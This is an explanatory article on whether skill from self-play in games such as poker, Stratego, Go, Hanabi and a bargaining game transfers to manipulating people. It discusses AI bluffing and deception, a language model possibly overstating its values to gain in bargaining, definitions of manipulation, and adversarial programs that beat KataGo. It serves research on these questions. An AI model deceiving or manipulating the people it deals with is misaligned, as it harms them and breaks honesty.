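# Does strategic skill learned against copies transfer to manipulating real humans?

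## The question, and how transfer to people is measured

In self-play, an artificial intelligence (AI) system trains by playing against or alongside copies of itself, either its current version or earlier ones. Programs trained this way have beaten the best human players at Go, chess and poker. Developers now use self-play on language models, the programs behind chatbots, which can bargain and argue in ordinary English. A system trained this way may never have played against or alongside a person. Researchers disagree about whether its skill still works on people, and in particular whether it lets the system take advantage of them.

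*Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) tests transfer to people with a version of the bargaining game Deal or No Deal. Two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls, and each has a private list of what every kind of item is worth. They exchange messages until one of them ends the talk, and then each submits a claim that the other cannot see. Both players score if the two claims fit together, and otherwise both get zero. Liao and colleagues had a language model play up to ten rounds of 500 games each against a copy of itself, and then had it play with people they had hired online.

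Transfer means that training without real people improves a model's results with them. Training against a copy may instead lower those results, if the two settle on a clipped code that a stranger cannot follow. If the trained model gets more points from a person than it did before, it may have learned to spot trades that suit both sides, or it may have learned to overstate how much it values the hats so that it can demand more in exchange for them. Both count as transfer, so a study that finds transfer still has to determine whether the model gained by honest trading or by deception.

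### Learning from copies

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and reward. At each step, the agent observes the situation, picks an action and receives a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and is now usually a neural network with many adjustable parameters. Training gradually changes the parameters so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. In *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) write the goal as maximizing the average of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r is the reward at each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

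In the bargaining game, the reward comes once, at the end. Liao and colleagues used a very simple learning rule. After each batch of 500 games, they calculated the average score and trained the model to imitate only the transcripts that beat it. Because the rule uses only the score, it doesn't distinguish between high scores that come from a fair trade, a lucky guess or a successful lie.

But the lie does have to succeed against the copy. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) say in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that a system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour raises its reward during training. In pure self-play, the only beliefs an agent is rewarded for distorting are those of another copy, so nothing in the training rewards it for finding a weakness that only humans have.

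In game theory, a best response is the strategy that earns most against a given strategy of the other players. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing strategy alone. If self-play converges, it converges to an equilibrium, as Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) point out in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. But it doesn't always converge. A rock-paper-scissors learner that responds only to its latest copy can keep cycling through the same strategies, which is one reason to keep past versions among the opponents. How well an equilibrium strategy does against a player who wasn't part of the training depends on the game.

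### Opposed, shared and mixed interests

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) orders games by how closely the players' interests agree. In a strictly opposed game, whenever one player gains, the other loses. In a shared game, the players gain and lose together. Games in between are mixed. The bargaining game can be any of the three, because Liao and colleagues gave each player a reward of X + λY, where X is the player's own score and Y is the other player's. If a deal brings one side 7 points and the other 4, the rewards are 3 and −3 when λ = −1 (opposed), 7 and 4 when λ = 0 (mixed), and 11 each when λ = 1 (shared).

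In a two-player game with directly opposed interests, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum payoff whatever the other player does, so a designer can use self-play to build a strong agent without knowing anything about the opponent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) contrasts this with games where interests are shared or mixed, which often have a vast number of incompatible solutions. For example, everyone can safely drive on the left, or everyone can safely drive on the right, but drivers who follow different rules on the same road could collide. An arbitrary agreement like this, useful only to those who share it, is called a convention.

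Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, illustrate the difference with a toy example. In the opposed game, the agent plans for the worst and takes a branch that guarantees it 3 points against a perfect opponent. When the human makes a mistake, the agent gets 7. In the shared game, the agent takes the branch worth 8, expecting its partner to do the rest, but the human makes a mistake and the team gets 1. An agent that has only met flawless copies can therefore be wrong about people and still get at least the score it planned for in the opposed game, while the same error in the shared game can leave it with far less.

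Players' interests are also strictly opposed in only a small share of games. If two players have two options each and only the ranking of outcomes matters, there are 144 distinct games, and *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* notes that the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Selling, advising and bargaining all involve partly shared and partly opposed interests, since a seller who manipulates a customer still needs the customer to agree to the sale. So the guarantee behind the results in Go and poker does not apply to most of the situations in which manipulation would matter.

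### Four meanings of "strategic skill"

"Strategic skill" can mean playing well, being hard to beat, exploiting a particular opponent, or manipulating a person. An agent can have any of the first three abilities without having the next one on the list.

Playing well means scoring highly on average against the opponents one actually meets, while being hard to beat depends on the worst case, which is how much an opponent built only to beat that player could win. KataGo plays Go at a superhuman level, yet *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports that programs trained against it won more than 97% of their games. These programs do not play Go well. They win by luring KataGo into serious blunders, and human experts have learned to do the same without a computer's help.

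Rock-paper-scissors shows the difference between being hard to beat and exploiting an opponent, which means gaining more than cautious play would by taking advantage of the opponent's predictable errors or habits. A player who picks each option at random a third of the time averages zero points against any opponent. This is true even against a program that always plays rock, which a player could beat by 1,000 points in 1,000 rounds by always playing paper. In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) matched 43 programs against one another in 1,000-round matches, and the best pattern-reader averaged 288 points a match. But an agent that stops playing randomly to punish a habit may become predictable itself. For this reason, Lanctot and colleagues argue that neither average earnings nor the worst case is enough to judge an agent by.

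One of those 43 programs plays whatever beats the opponent's most frequent move. It would steadily beat a person who favours rock. This is exploitation without manipulation, because the program only counts the person's moves, without telling them anything false or influencing their judgement.

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons that the listener can examine and reject. Manipulation gets around the listener's reasoning by misrepresenting things or playing on biases. Carroll, Chan and colleagues find four ingredients in the existing definitions (incentive, intent, covertness and harm) but no agreement on which are essential. For example, some would say manipulation can be beneficial, as when making organ donation the default raises registrations through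 people's inertia.

As a working definition, manipulating a person means changing what they believe or do by deceiving them or exploiting their weaknesses rather than by giving them good reasons. A poker bluff fits this definition awkwardly. It plants a false belief, but all the players have agreed to allow bluffing, and a program can bluff well without knowing anything about its opponent.

### Four scores

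Studies report up to four numbers for the same agent, depending on who takes the other seat.

The easiest measure to obtain is the agent's score when it plays with a copy of itself. This score shows that training has improved something, and in a game with shared rewards it also shows how well the agent's habits work when every player has them. In a zero-sum game the score is useless, because one copy's gain is the other's loss and the average is always zero.

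Cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition for shared games. Researchers train the same method several times from different random starting points, then have every resulting agent play with every other, with each pair swapping seats. The gap is the average score of agents playing with their own copies minus the average cross-play score. A large gap shows that the agents rely on arbitrary conventions.

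In a game from Hu and colleagues, two players each choose one of ten identical levers and earn a point if they choose the same one. An agent trained by self-play settles on one lever and scores 1.0 with its copy. Agents from two separate training runs match one time in ten, for an average of 0.1, so the gap between the two scores is 0.9.

A small gap can overstate how well agents will work with people, because agents trained by the same method may share habits that no human has. Such agents will coordinate with each other but still confuse people. Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, note that researchers rarely test directly whether cross-play rankings predict results with people. They plan to test this with 100 participants, who will play alone and with each of four kinds of agent, so that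 the analysis can compare the agents against each participant's own baseline.

A closer test uses a human proxy, a program trained to imitate human players. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built one for Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and depend on hints. They first trained a network to predict human moves from more than 100,000 recorded games. Because a network trained only by imitation plays badly in unfamiliar positions, they then improved it by self-play, with a penalty for departing from the human style. To check that it still played like a human, they tested, among other things, how well it predicted human moves in games it had not seen.

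Proxies are easy to use and, unlike human volunteers, give repeatable results. But a proxy represents only the people in its data, in this case an online community with its own elaborate hinting conventions. A proxy may also adapt less than people do. Carroll, Shah and colleagues suspected that their proxy made self-play agents look worse than they were, because real partners learned the agents' odd habits and worked around them.

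The error can go the other way when an agent is tested on simulated users, which are language models playing the part of a person in conversation. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found the simulators too cooperative, which inflated the agent's success. So a good score with a simulator may not carry over to people.

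Only an agent's score with real people measures whether its skill transfers to manipulating them. This score is expensive to collect and noisy, and it depends on who the people are, what they stand to gain and how much practice they have had. Both the agent and the person contribute to it.

### Reading a score against people

A program that wins 80% of its games against people plays better than they do, but its win rate alone doesn't show whether it deceived them. It may have won without deception, by calculating further ahead or making fewer mistakes. In a game where the players have opposing interests, even a perfectly cautious agent profits from human errors without targeting them.

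Akbulut and colleagues measure how often a model uses manipulative cues (the process) separately from how far people's beliefs and actions shift (the outcome). A control group reads static information cards instead of talking to the model. Even with this control, they call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy", because a person who changed position may have done so for good reasons. A model's rate of manipulative cues did not consistently predict its success. To show that self-play taught an agent to manipulate, a study would need both measures, before and after training.

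Transfer should be measured as the agent's average score with people after training minus its average score with comparable people before training, and it can be negative. The score with people before training is easy to neglect. In the shared version of the bargaining game, the untrained model of Liao and colleagues scored 0.7 with its own copy and 4.6 with people, who steered it past its mistakes by suggesting what to claim. If a study had recorded only the 0.7 before training and then a score of 4.6 with people afterward, it would report a more than sixfold improvement even though training had contributed nothing. Even a clear gain with people doesn't show what has transferred, because an agent that has merely stopped filing invalid claims will do better with everyone.

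### Two expectations

One camp expects training on games to build general competence, because games require planning, inference from incomplete information and adjustment to what others do, which are useful anywhere. *Stratagem* (2026), a proposal for training language models through games, describes a growing body of work based on this hypothesis, with hoped-for gains extending to mathematics and programming. It identifies the obstacle as ordinary self-play's tendency to teach tricks specific to the game. If this camp is right, the score with copies, the cross-play score and the score with people should rise together.

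The other camp expects agents trained with copies to learn brittle conventions. Carroll, Shah and colleagues argue that agents that assume their partner is like them can converge on ways of coordinating that people don't understand and can't take part in. They cite Hanabi agents that came to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was safe to play. On this view, training raises an agent's score with copies, while its scores with strangers, human or artificial, stay flat or fall. The prediction is strongest for cooperative games and weakest for strictly competitive ones, where the agent has no partner who needs to understand its moves.

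The two views also differ about deception. If competence carries over, skill at misleading a copy may carry over too, but if agents learn mostly conventions, a lie tuned to a copy's reactions should often fail to deceive a human. The contrast is less clear for language models. They are first trained on human writing, so a copy of one already roughly resembles a person, unlike a copy of a Go program. That writing also contains plenty of manipulation to imitate, as Carroll, Chan and colleagues observe.

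## Games of pure opposition: why learned bluffing works on people

Self-play programs learned to bluff against copies of themselves, yet bluffing has helped them beat leading human players at poker and the board game Stratego. The explanation starts from a theorem about two-player zero-sum games, in which the two payoffs always add up to zero.

### A floor under the average score

Let v(A, B) be the first player's average payoff when the first player uses strategy A and the second uses strategy B, and mark a pair of equilibrium strategies with stars. *Off-Policy Exploitability-Evaluation in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2020) gives the equilibrium condition, which must hold for every A and every B:

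v(A, B*) ≤ v(A*, B*) ≤ v(A*, B)

The middle term is the value of the game. The left half means that the first player can't gain by unilaterally departing from A*. The right half means the same for the second player, because in a zero-sum game any departure that helped the second player would lower the first player's payoff. So a player who sticks to A* never averages less than the value of the game, which is known as the minimax guarantee. The guarantee holds against people because the B on the right can be any strategy, even that of someone who has studied A* for a year. It applies only to averages, so a player who follows A* can still lose a hand or a match.

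*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, reports that in finite two-player zero-sum games, some self-play algorithms converge to a policy that no opponent can beat on average, if neither seat has an advantage and the designers have enough computing power and a large enough network.

One family of algorithms works by reducing regret. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) defines regret as the gap between what the best fixed alternative would have earned in hindsight and what the learner earned. If both learners' average regret shrinks to zero, the average of the strategies they have used approaches an equilibrium, even if their current strategies keep changing. Counterfactual regret minimization reduces regret separately at every decision point in a game. By 2015, the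 program Cepheus had a nearly perfect strategy for two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes (*SpinGPT*, 2025).

Stratego has far too many positions for a program to store a regret for each one. DeepNash, by Perolat and colleagues, instead trains on a modified game that penalizes straying from a reference strategy, which stops the learner from cycling. Once the learner settles, its strategy becomes the new reference, and the process repeats. In small games this provably leads to an equilibrium of the original game, but a neural network playing full Stratego only approximates one.

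### What it costs to exploit a habit

The guarantee is purely defensive. Suppose a person plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A program that picks each option a third of the time still averages 0 per round. Always playing paper would win half the rounds, lose a quarter and tie the rest, for an average of 0.25. But if the person notices and switches to scissors, the program loses 1 per round. As a compromise, it could play paper in a fifth of the rounds and choose at random with equal odds in the others. It would then gain an average of 0.05 per round from the person's habit, but risk losing an average of 0.2 per round if the person switches to scissors.

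Exploitability is a strategy's worst-case loss relative to the value of the game. It is 0 for random play, 0.2 for the compromise and 1 for always playing paper. *StratFormer* (2026) describes the same trade-off in larger games, where equilibrium play is safe but gives up possible winnings, and a best response to a mistaken model of the opponent may be highly exploitable. Brown and Sandholm add in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that, outside small games, existing methods for exploiting opponents needed to observe them for too long to compete with human ability. Their program Pluribus therefore plays a fixed strategy that does not adapt to its opponents' tendencies.

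Other researchers have tried to exploit opponents safely, which Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, define as profiting from an opponent's errors while still guaranteeing at least the value of the game. In one approach, which *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) credits to Ganzfried and Sandholm, the agent departs from equilibrium only within an explicit limit, based on the match so far and a model of the opponent. Rock-paper-scissors leaves no room for this, because every departure from equal thirds loses on average to some reply. In large games, programs know the equilibrium only approximately, so the guaranteed minimum is itself uncertain. Jeary and Turrini therefore measure safety against the worst case of the strategy the program already has.

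Designers can also accept some risk. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) describes agents that plan for an opponent who follows the predicted habits only some of the time. With the right settings, such an agent gives up only a little profit and becomes much less exploitable. Patrick, a poker program described in *Playing the Player* (2025), goes further and is built entirely around human mistakes. It made a profit over 64,267 hands against 7,159 people at stakes of one and two cents. The trial used "fast-fold" poker, in which players move to a new table after every hand, so few of them had much chance to learn and exploit Patrick's habits.

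### Where bluffing comes from

Bluffing arises even in a very small poker game. Two players each put $1 in the pot. The bettor gets an ace or a queen with equal probability, and the caller always has a king. The bettor looks at the card and either bets $2 or checks, which means betting nothing. After a check, the player with the higher card wins the pot. After a bet, the caller can fold and give up the pot, or match the $2 and compare cards.

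The bettor should always bet an ace. If the bettor never bets a queen, the caller can safely fold to every bet, and the bettor wins $1 with the ace and loses $1 with the queen, for an average profit of zero. So the bettor needs to bluff with a queen some of the time. The table shows the bettor's average profit per hand.

| How often the bettor bluffs with a queen | Caller always folds | Caller calls half the time | Caller always calls |
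|---|---|---|---|
| Never | $0.00 | $0.50 | $1.00 |
| Half the time | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Always | $1.00 | $0.50 | $0.00 |

Bluffing with half of the queens guarantees 50 cents a hand. At that rate, two bets in three come from an ace and one comes from a queen. Compared with folding, a call costs the caller $2 against an ace and gains $4 against a queen, which comes out even over three bets. The other two rows can earn more, but only from a caller who makes the right mistake and doesn't correct it. (The bettor's seat has an advantage in this game, so the players would have to take turns in it to make the match fair.)

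Self-play reaches the middle row without modeling how the caller thinks. If the copy in the caller's seat folds too much, bluffs earn more and become more frequent. Calling then becomes more profitable, so the copy calls more and bluffs start to lose money. A regret-minimizing learner averages out these swings. Real poker has far more cards and bet sizes, but *Local Updates, Global Learning (LUGL)* (2026) notes that simplified versions still capture the problem of balancing bets on good hands with bluffs, which is why researchers use them as benchmarks.

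Against a caller who calls half the time, a queen loses $1 on average whether the bettor bluffs or checks, so the bluffs themselves earn nothing extra. The whole profit comes from the aces, which earn $2 on average instead of $1 because the caller has to call some of the bets.

This is deception in a limited sense. When the bettor bluffs, the caller thinks an ace is twice as likely as a queen, and the bettor may win the pot because of it. But the caller's estimate is correct over all the bets, and the bettor could publish the strategy without losing any money, whereas most lies stop working once the victim knows how often the liar lies. An equilibrium bluff works on people, as it does on copies, because they can't see the card, and it doesn't depend on any weakness in human reasoning.

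Stratego gives more scope for bluffing. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. When two pieces meet, the players reveal both and remove the weaker one. In one game that Perolat and colleagues describe, DeepNash chased a person's 8 with a scout, a weak piece, as if it were a 10. The person brought up a spy, the one piece that can capture a 10 by attacking it, and lost the spy to the scout. In another game, a person mistook DeepNash's hidden 10 for a weaker piece, attacked it with an 8 and lost the 8. DeepNash has no explicit model of its opponent. Perolat and colleagues say they use words like "deception" for convenience, to describe the moves as a human observer naturally would. They picked these games as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often such bluffs succeed.

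### Matches against people

Libratus was the first program to beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which players choose the size of their bets. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm) reports a match of 120,000 hands against four leading specialists. The match took 20 days at a Pittsburgh casino in January 2017. *Science AMA Series* (Sandholm and Brown, 2023) puts the program's total winnings at $1.8 million in chips and the professionals' prize pool at $200,000. The program therefore won $15 a hand, or 15 big blinds per 100 hands, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets. A strong professional usually wins about 5 big blinds per 100 hands, according to *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026).

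Libratus did use information about the people it was playing. Each day it analysed the bet sizes they used most heavily, but Carnegie Mellon University describes the purpose as fixing weaknesses in the program's own strategy. *Learning to Play* (2026) says that algorithms of this kind do not exploit imperfect play as a human would. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), however, concludes from Libratus's surprisingly large bets that a strong enough AI will readily exploit patterns in human expectations. The match is weak evidence for this. Professionals may well have handled the large bets badly because they rarely saw them, but that does not show that Libratus chose those bets because they were unfamiliar.

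A defensive strategy can win by this much because poker and Stratego, unlike rock-paper-scissors, allow outright mistakes, such as folding an unbeatable hand. These mistakes hurt the player who makes them even if the opponent isn't looking for them.

DeepNash's results against people were weaker than they first looked. In 2022 it won 42 of 50 ranked games on the Gravon website and rose to third in the rankings. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) points out that most strong players had already left Gravon. The remaining opponents didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for its weaknesses. At the 2023 world championship DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and it lost most of its games against the highest-ranked players it met.

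Sokota and colleagues gave their own program, Ataraxos, a harder test. It had learned Stratego from 163 million games against itself, and they had it play 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. They told him the program would not adapt to him, and paid him $1,000 plus $100 for every win and $50 for every draw. Niemeijer therefore had time to find a weakness and a reason to keep using it. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. At the 2025 world championship, it won 38 of 40 games against attendees. In Barrage, a shorter variant with more bluffing, another version won all four of its 50-game series against three former world champions, though one was close, with 26 wins, 21 losses and 3 draws.

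Before each move, Ataraxos estimates the opponent's hidden pieces with a network trained only on its own games, so in effect it treats a human as another copy. When the researchers removed a penalty that keeps the program's search close to its trained strategy, its rating fell from 2218 to 1733, below the 2095 it had without any search. They found that the search was overfitting to quirks of its own network that other opponents don't share. With the penalty in place, the approach worked on people.

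Players noticed that Ataraxos used some common bluffs less often than humans do, and used others that humans consider too risky. They also felt that its opponents always made the moves that helped it. The program had learned nothing about people and didn't adjust to them, though someone who lost to it might well say it had manipulated them.

The same pattern appeared in Generals.io, an online strategy game with hidden information. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded their agent only for winning. It came first in all ten weekly standings during two months on the public two-player ladder, and beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18. The latest poker benchmark is weaker evidence about play against humans. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* calls its self-play program the strongest at no-limit hold'em because it beat Slumbot,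 a former computer champion, by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands.

### The holes that self-play leaves

A program can beat every human it meets and still be far from an equilibrium, as attacks on the Go program KataGo show. Wang and colleagues trained their attackers against a frozen copy of KataGo, using KataGo's own network to predict its replies. Training them took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. In the most effective attack, KataGo's stones form a ring, which the attacker captures because KataGo fails to protect it in time. This attack still won 72% of games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. The attacking program nevertheless loses to human amateurs, while KataGo beats professionals.

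An equilibrium strategy for Go would not have this weakness. KataGo's copies apparently didn't expose it in play, so KataGo had no chance to learn the defence, which a person can explain to a novice.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways of fixing this weakness in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* One was already in use by KataGo's developer, who had been starting a small share of the program's self-play games from ring positions. The retrained program defended well against the original attacker, but a new version of the attack won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 search steps per move, which is enough for superhuman play. After more training of the same kind, another version won 56% against the May 2024 network, even at 65,536 steps. The researchers also found an unrelated trick that makes KataGo pointlessly give away two stones.

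Next they alternated between training an attacker and training the defender, for nine rounds. A fresh attacker, using less than 5% of the defender's computing power, then won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 steps, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. The ninth-round attacker did better against deep search and won 42% at 65,536 steps. They also replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, the type used in language models, and this version lost 78% of games to a retrained attacker. *ResTNet* (2024) used a mix of the two types and significantly reduced the original attack's success rate from about 70%, but Tseng and colleagues describe such a hybrid as still vulnerable. Human experts could carry out several of the new attacks by hand. Tseng and colleagues ruled out the network type as the cause and suspect self-play itself, because a single opponent with the same strength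 and way of reasoning may discourage exploration.

Ataraxos is clearly stronger than the best humans at Stratego, but its matches don't show that it is close to unbeatable. One expert playing twenty games, however well motivated, is much less likely to find its weaknesses than a program trained to look for them. KataGo was also superhuman before anyone found the ring attack.

The attackers are also the clearest case of exploitation in this area, and they learned to exploit their victim by playing thousands of games against it. An agent trained only with copies has had no such practice against people. Self-play can also fail in strictly opposed games, as it did for the language model of Liao and colleagues in the strictly competitive version of their bargaining game.

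### Beyond two opposed players

With three players, the guarantee disappears even if the payoffs still add up to zero. Suppose each player picks heads or tails, and anyone who is alone in their choice pays $1 to each of the others. If all three choose at random, each averages zero and nobody can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium. But if two of them always pick heads, whether by agreement or just out of habit, they are never alone. The third player, still choosing at random, is alone half the time and loses $1 per round on average.

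Pluribus won at six-player poker without this protection. Carnegie Mellon University describes two experiments in 2019, one in which Pluribus played 10,000 hands against 13 professionals, five at a time, and another in which two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of it. Pluribus came out ahead in both, although *SpinGPT* notes that one top professional finished roughly even. Poker forbids players to team up, which removes much of the danger in the coin game. But Pluribus's success is an experimental finding about poker, and no theorem extends it to other games with several players.

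When interests are partly shared, the proof fails at an earlier step. It relies on the other player gaining whatever an opponent loses by departing from equilibrium. If both players want a deal, one player's mistake can leave both worse off. Bakhtin and colleagues say that in games involving cooperation, self-play without human data may fail to find a policy that works well with people, even with unlimited computing power. In the seven-player negotiation game Diplomacy, an algorithm that was superhuman in two-player versions did poorly alongside several humans.

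## Private conventions and the other-play remedy

When players share every reward, self-play can produce agents that score perfectly together but can't work with a stranger. A guessing game, simplified from a toy problem discussed in *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025), illustrates this. One player sees either a cat or a dog and switches on a red or a blue light. The other player sees only the light and guesses the animal. Both gain 10 points if the guess is right and lose 10 if it is wrong.

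Red can mean cat and blue dog, or the reverse, and either code works perfectly. At first, two copies signal and guess almost at random. Suppose the guesser happens to pick the cat 51% of the time after red and the dog 51% of the time after blue. A signaller that always uses red for cats and blue for dogs will succeed 51% of the time, and one that does the opposite will succeed 49% of the time. Training therefore nudges the signaller toward using red for cats. Red then becomes better evidence of a cat, so the guesser learns to pick the cat more often after red. The two habits reinforce each other until red always means cat. In another training run, the initial imbalance may go the other way, and red will come to mean dog.

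Each pair trained together earns 10 points a game. But if a signaller from one run is paired with a guesser that learned the opposite code, they lose 10 points every time. Over many runs, about half of the pairings between runs have matching codes, so the average cross-play score is around zero. Training doesn't discourage these private codes, because the reward depends only on correct guesses and a copy always uses the same code.

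Training can even lead agents to use a private code instead of a clear message. In some kitchens that Gessler and colleagues designed for a cooking game, only one of the two cooks can see which dish to make. That cook can press a button that shows the other cook the recipe, but pressing it lowers the score. Agents trained by self-play avoid this penalty by using other signals, such as putting an ingredient on a particular counter. In the simpler of these kitchens, they average 154 points with their own copies and −55 in cross-play. With an unfamiliar partner, they may stall or keep delivering the wrong dish.

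### Self-play agents in a kitchen with people

Carroll, Shah and colleagues tested self-play agents with people in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks move around a small grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it, which earns both of them 20 points. The researchers used five kitchens and trained separate agents for each. One kitchen is so cramped that the cooks easily bump into each other, and in another, neither cook can make soup alone.

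To build a model of human play, the researchers recorded pairs of people and kept between 12 and 17 games for each kitchen. They split these games in half and trained a network on each half to predict a person's next move. One network was the training partner for a new agent. The other was the human proxy, which the agent was paired with only in testing, so it couldn't score well just by learning the quirks of its training partner. Agents that trained with the human model from the start often let it do all the work, so in most kitchens the researchers began with self-play and gradually switched to the model.

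The self-play agents did very well with their own copies, but with the proxy they struggled to match even a program that imitated people. The agent trained with the human model did much better. It still fell short of an agent trained with the proxy itself, because the model and the proxy behaved somewhat differently.

The researchers then recruited 60 people online, and each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. In three kitchens, people scored higher with the agent trained with the human model than with either the self-play agent or a third agent trained in a small population. In the other two, they scored about the same with it as with the better of those agents. In some kitchens, people scored higher with it than pairs of people did with each other.

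Its overall advantage over self-play was statistically significant (p = 0.01) when 41 games were excluded, including those in which people mostly watched the agent or got in its way. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage was not quite significant (p = 0.06). The benefit of the human model was therefore less certain with real people than with the proxy.

The self-play agents' mistakes were often simple. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one. When a person filled the bottom pot, the agents waited for soup from the top. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents usually relied on both cooks going around in one particular direction. They kept colliding with people who went the other way until those people stepped aside.

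Some of these mistakes don't come from private codes. Carroll, Shah and colleagues considered another explanation, that the human model simply exposed their agent to more varied situations. Gessler and colleagues later tested this. They trained ten agents for each kitchen, collected positions from games between agents from different runs, and started further training from those positions. Each agent still trained only with a copy of itself, so agents from different runs had no chance to agree on a code. The table shows average scores.

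| Kitchen | Self-play agents with own copy | Self-play agents in cross-play | Cross-play after training from varied positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

Most of the loss in cross-play therefore came from unfamiliar positions. An agent that has always received onions on one counter may freeze when they arrive on another, even if both cooks have the same plan. But Carroll, Shah and colleagues also tested a program that could plan from any position, and it still did badly with the proxy. Much of its trouble seemed to come from expecting its partner to move as efficiently as possible, when people are much slower. So the results from the original kitchens show that self-play agents work badly with people,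 but they are weak evidence that private codes are the main cause.

The newer kitchens, where one cook has to tell the other the recipe, are better evidence. In those kitchens, training from varied positions raised the cross-play score only from −55 to −17.

### Hints with a second meaning

Hanabi depends even more on communication. Players try to build a stack in each of five colours, playing the cards in order from 1 to 5. A perfect score is 25, and a third mistake ends the game. Players can give a limited number of hints, each identifying all the cards of one colour or one number in a partner's hand.

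A hint has to be true, but on its own it conveys little, so good players give hints a second meaning. In self-play, any second meaning works if the copy uses it too.

*The Hanabi Challenge*, the 2019 paper that proposed the game as a test for AI, found that learning agents from independent training runs scored barely above zero when paired. Hu and colleagues found a similar result with a stronger method. Their agents averaged 23.97 points with their own copies and 2.52 in cross-play. In one low-scoring pairing, an agent gave a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

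### Training with shuffled labels

Hu and colleagues designed other-play for zero-shot coordination, which means cooperating well with a new partner at the first meeting. Let J(A, B) be the expected score when one player uses strategy A and the other uses strategy B. Self-play looks for the strategy π that maximizes J(π, π). Other-play maximizes

the average of J(π, φ(π)) over every φ in Φ

Φ is the set of the game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling its moves and observations that leave the rules and rewards unchanged, and φ(π) is the strategy π relabelled by the symmetry φ. In the cat-and-dog game, the partner would have red and blue swapped in half of the training games. Any colour code would then fail half the time and average zero, so the reward now penalizes a private code.

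Hu and colleagues illustrate the effect with a variant of the lever game in which two players score 1.0 for matching on any of nine levers and 0.9 for matching on the tenth. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine, because that scores highest with a copy. Two agents from separate runs will then match about one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11.

Under other-play, choosing a 1.0 lever also earns only 1/9 × 1.0 = 0.11 on average, because the relabelling can turn the partner's choice into any of the nine. Only one lever pays 0.9, so relabelling never moves it, and two players who choose it always match and earn 0.9. Other-play therefore earns 0.1 less with copies but about 0.79 more with strangers who reason the same way.

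In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues shuffled the five colours separately for each agent at the start of every training game. When one agent hinted "red", its partner might see a hint about green, so a code tied to a particular colour no longer worked. They didn't shuffle the numbers, because the rules depend on their order.

The researchers trained 12 agents with each of four methods. Two of the methods added a task in which the agent predicted whether it could safely play or discard each of its own cards.

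| Training method | Average score with own copy | Average score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play with card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-play greatly improved cross-play and barely lowered the score with copies. The prediction task alone helped even more than other-play alone, probably because it kept agents focused on what a hint reveals about the cards.

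Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each played one game with the best other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. Two different people played each deck, one with each agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost all their lives in 45% of games with the other-play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. The other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and did worse on three.

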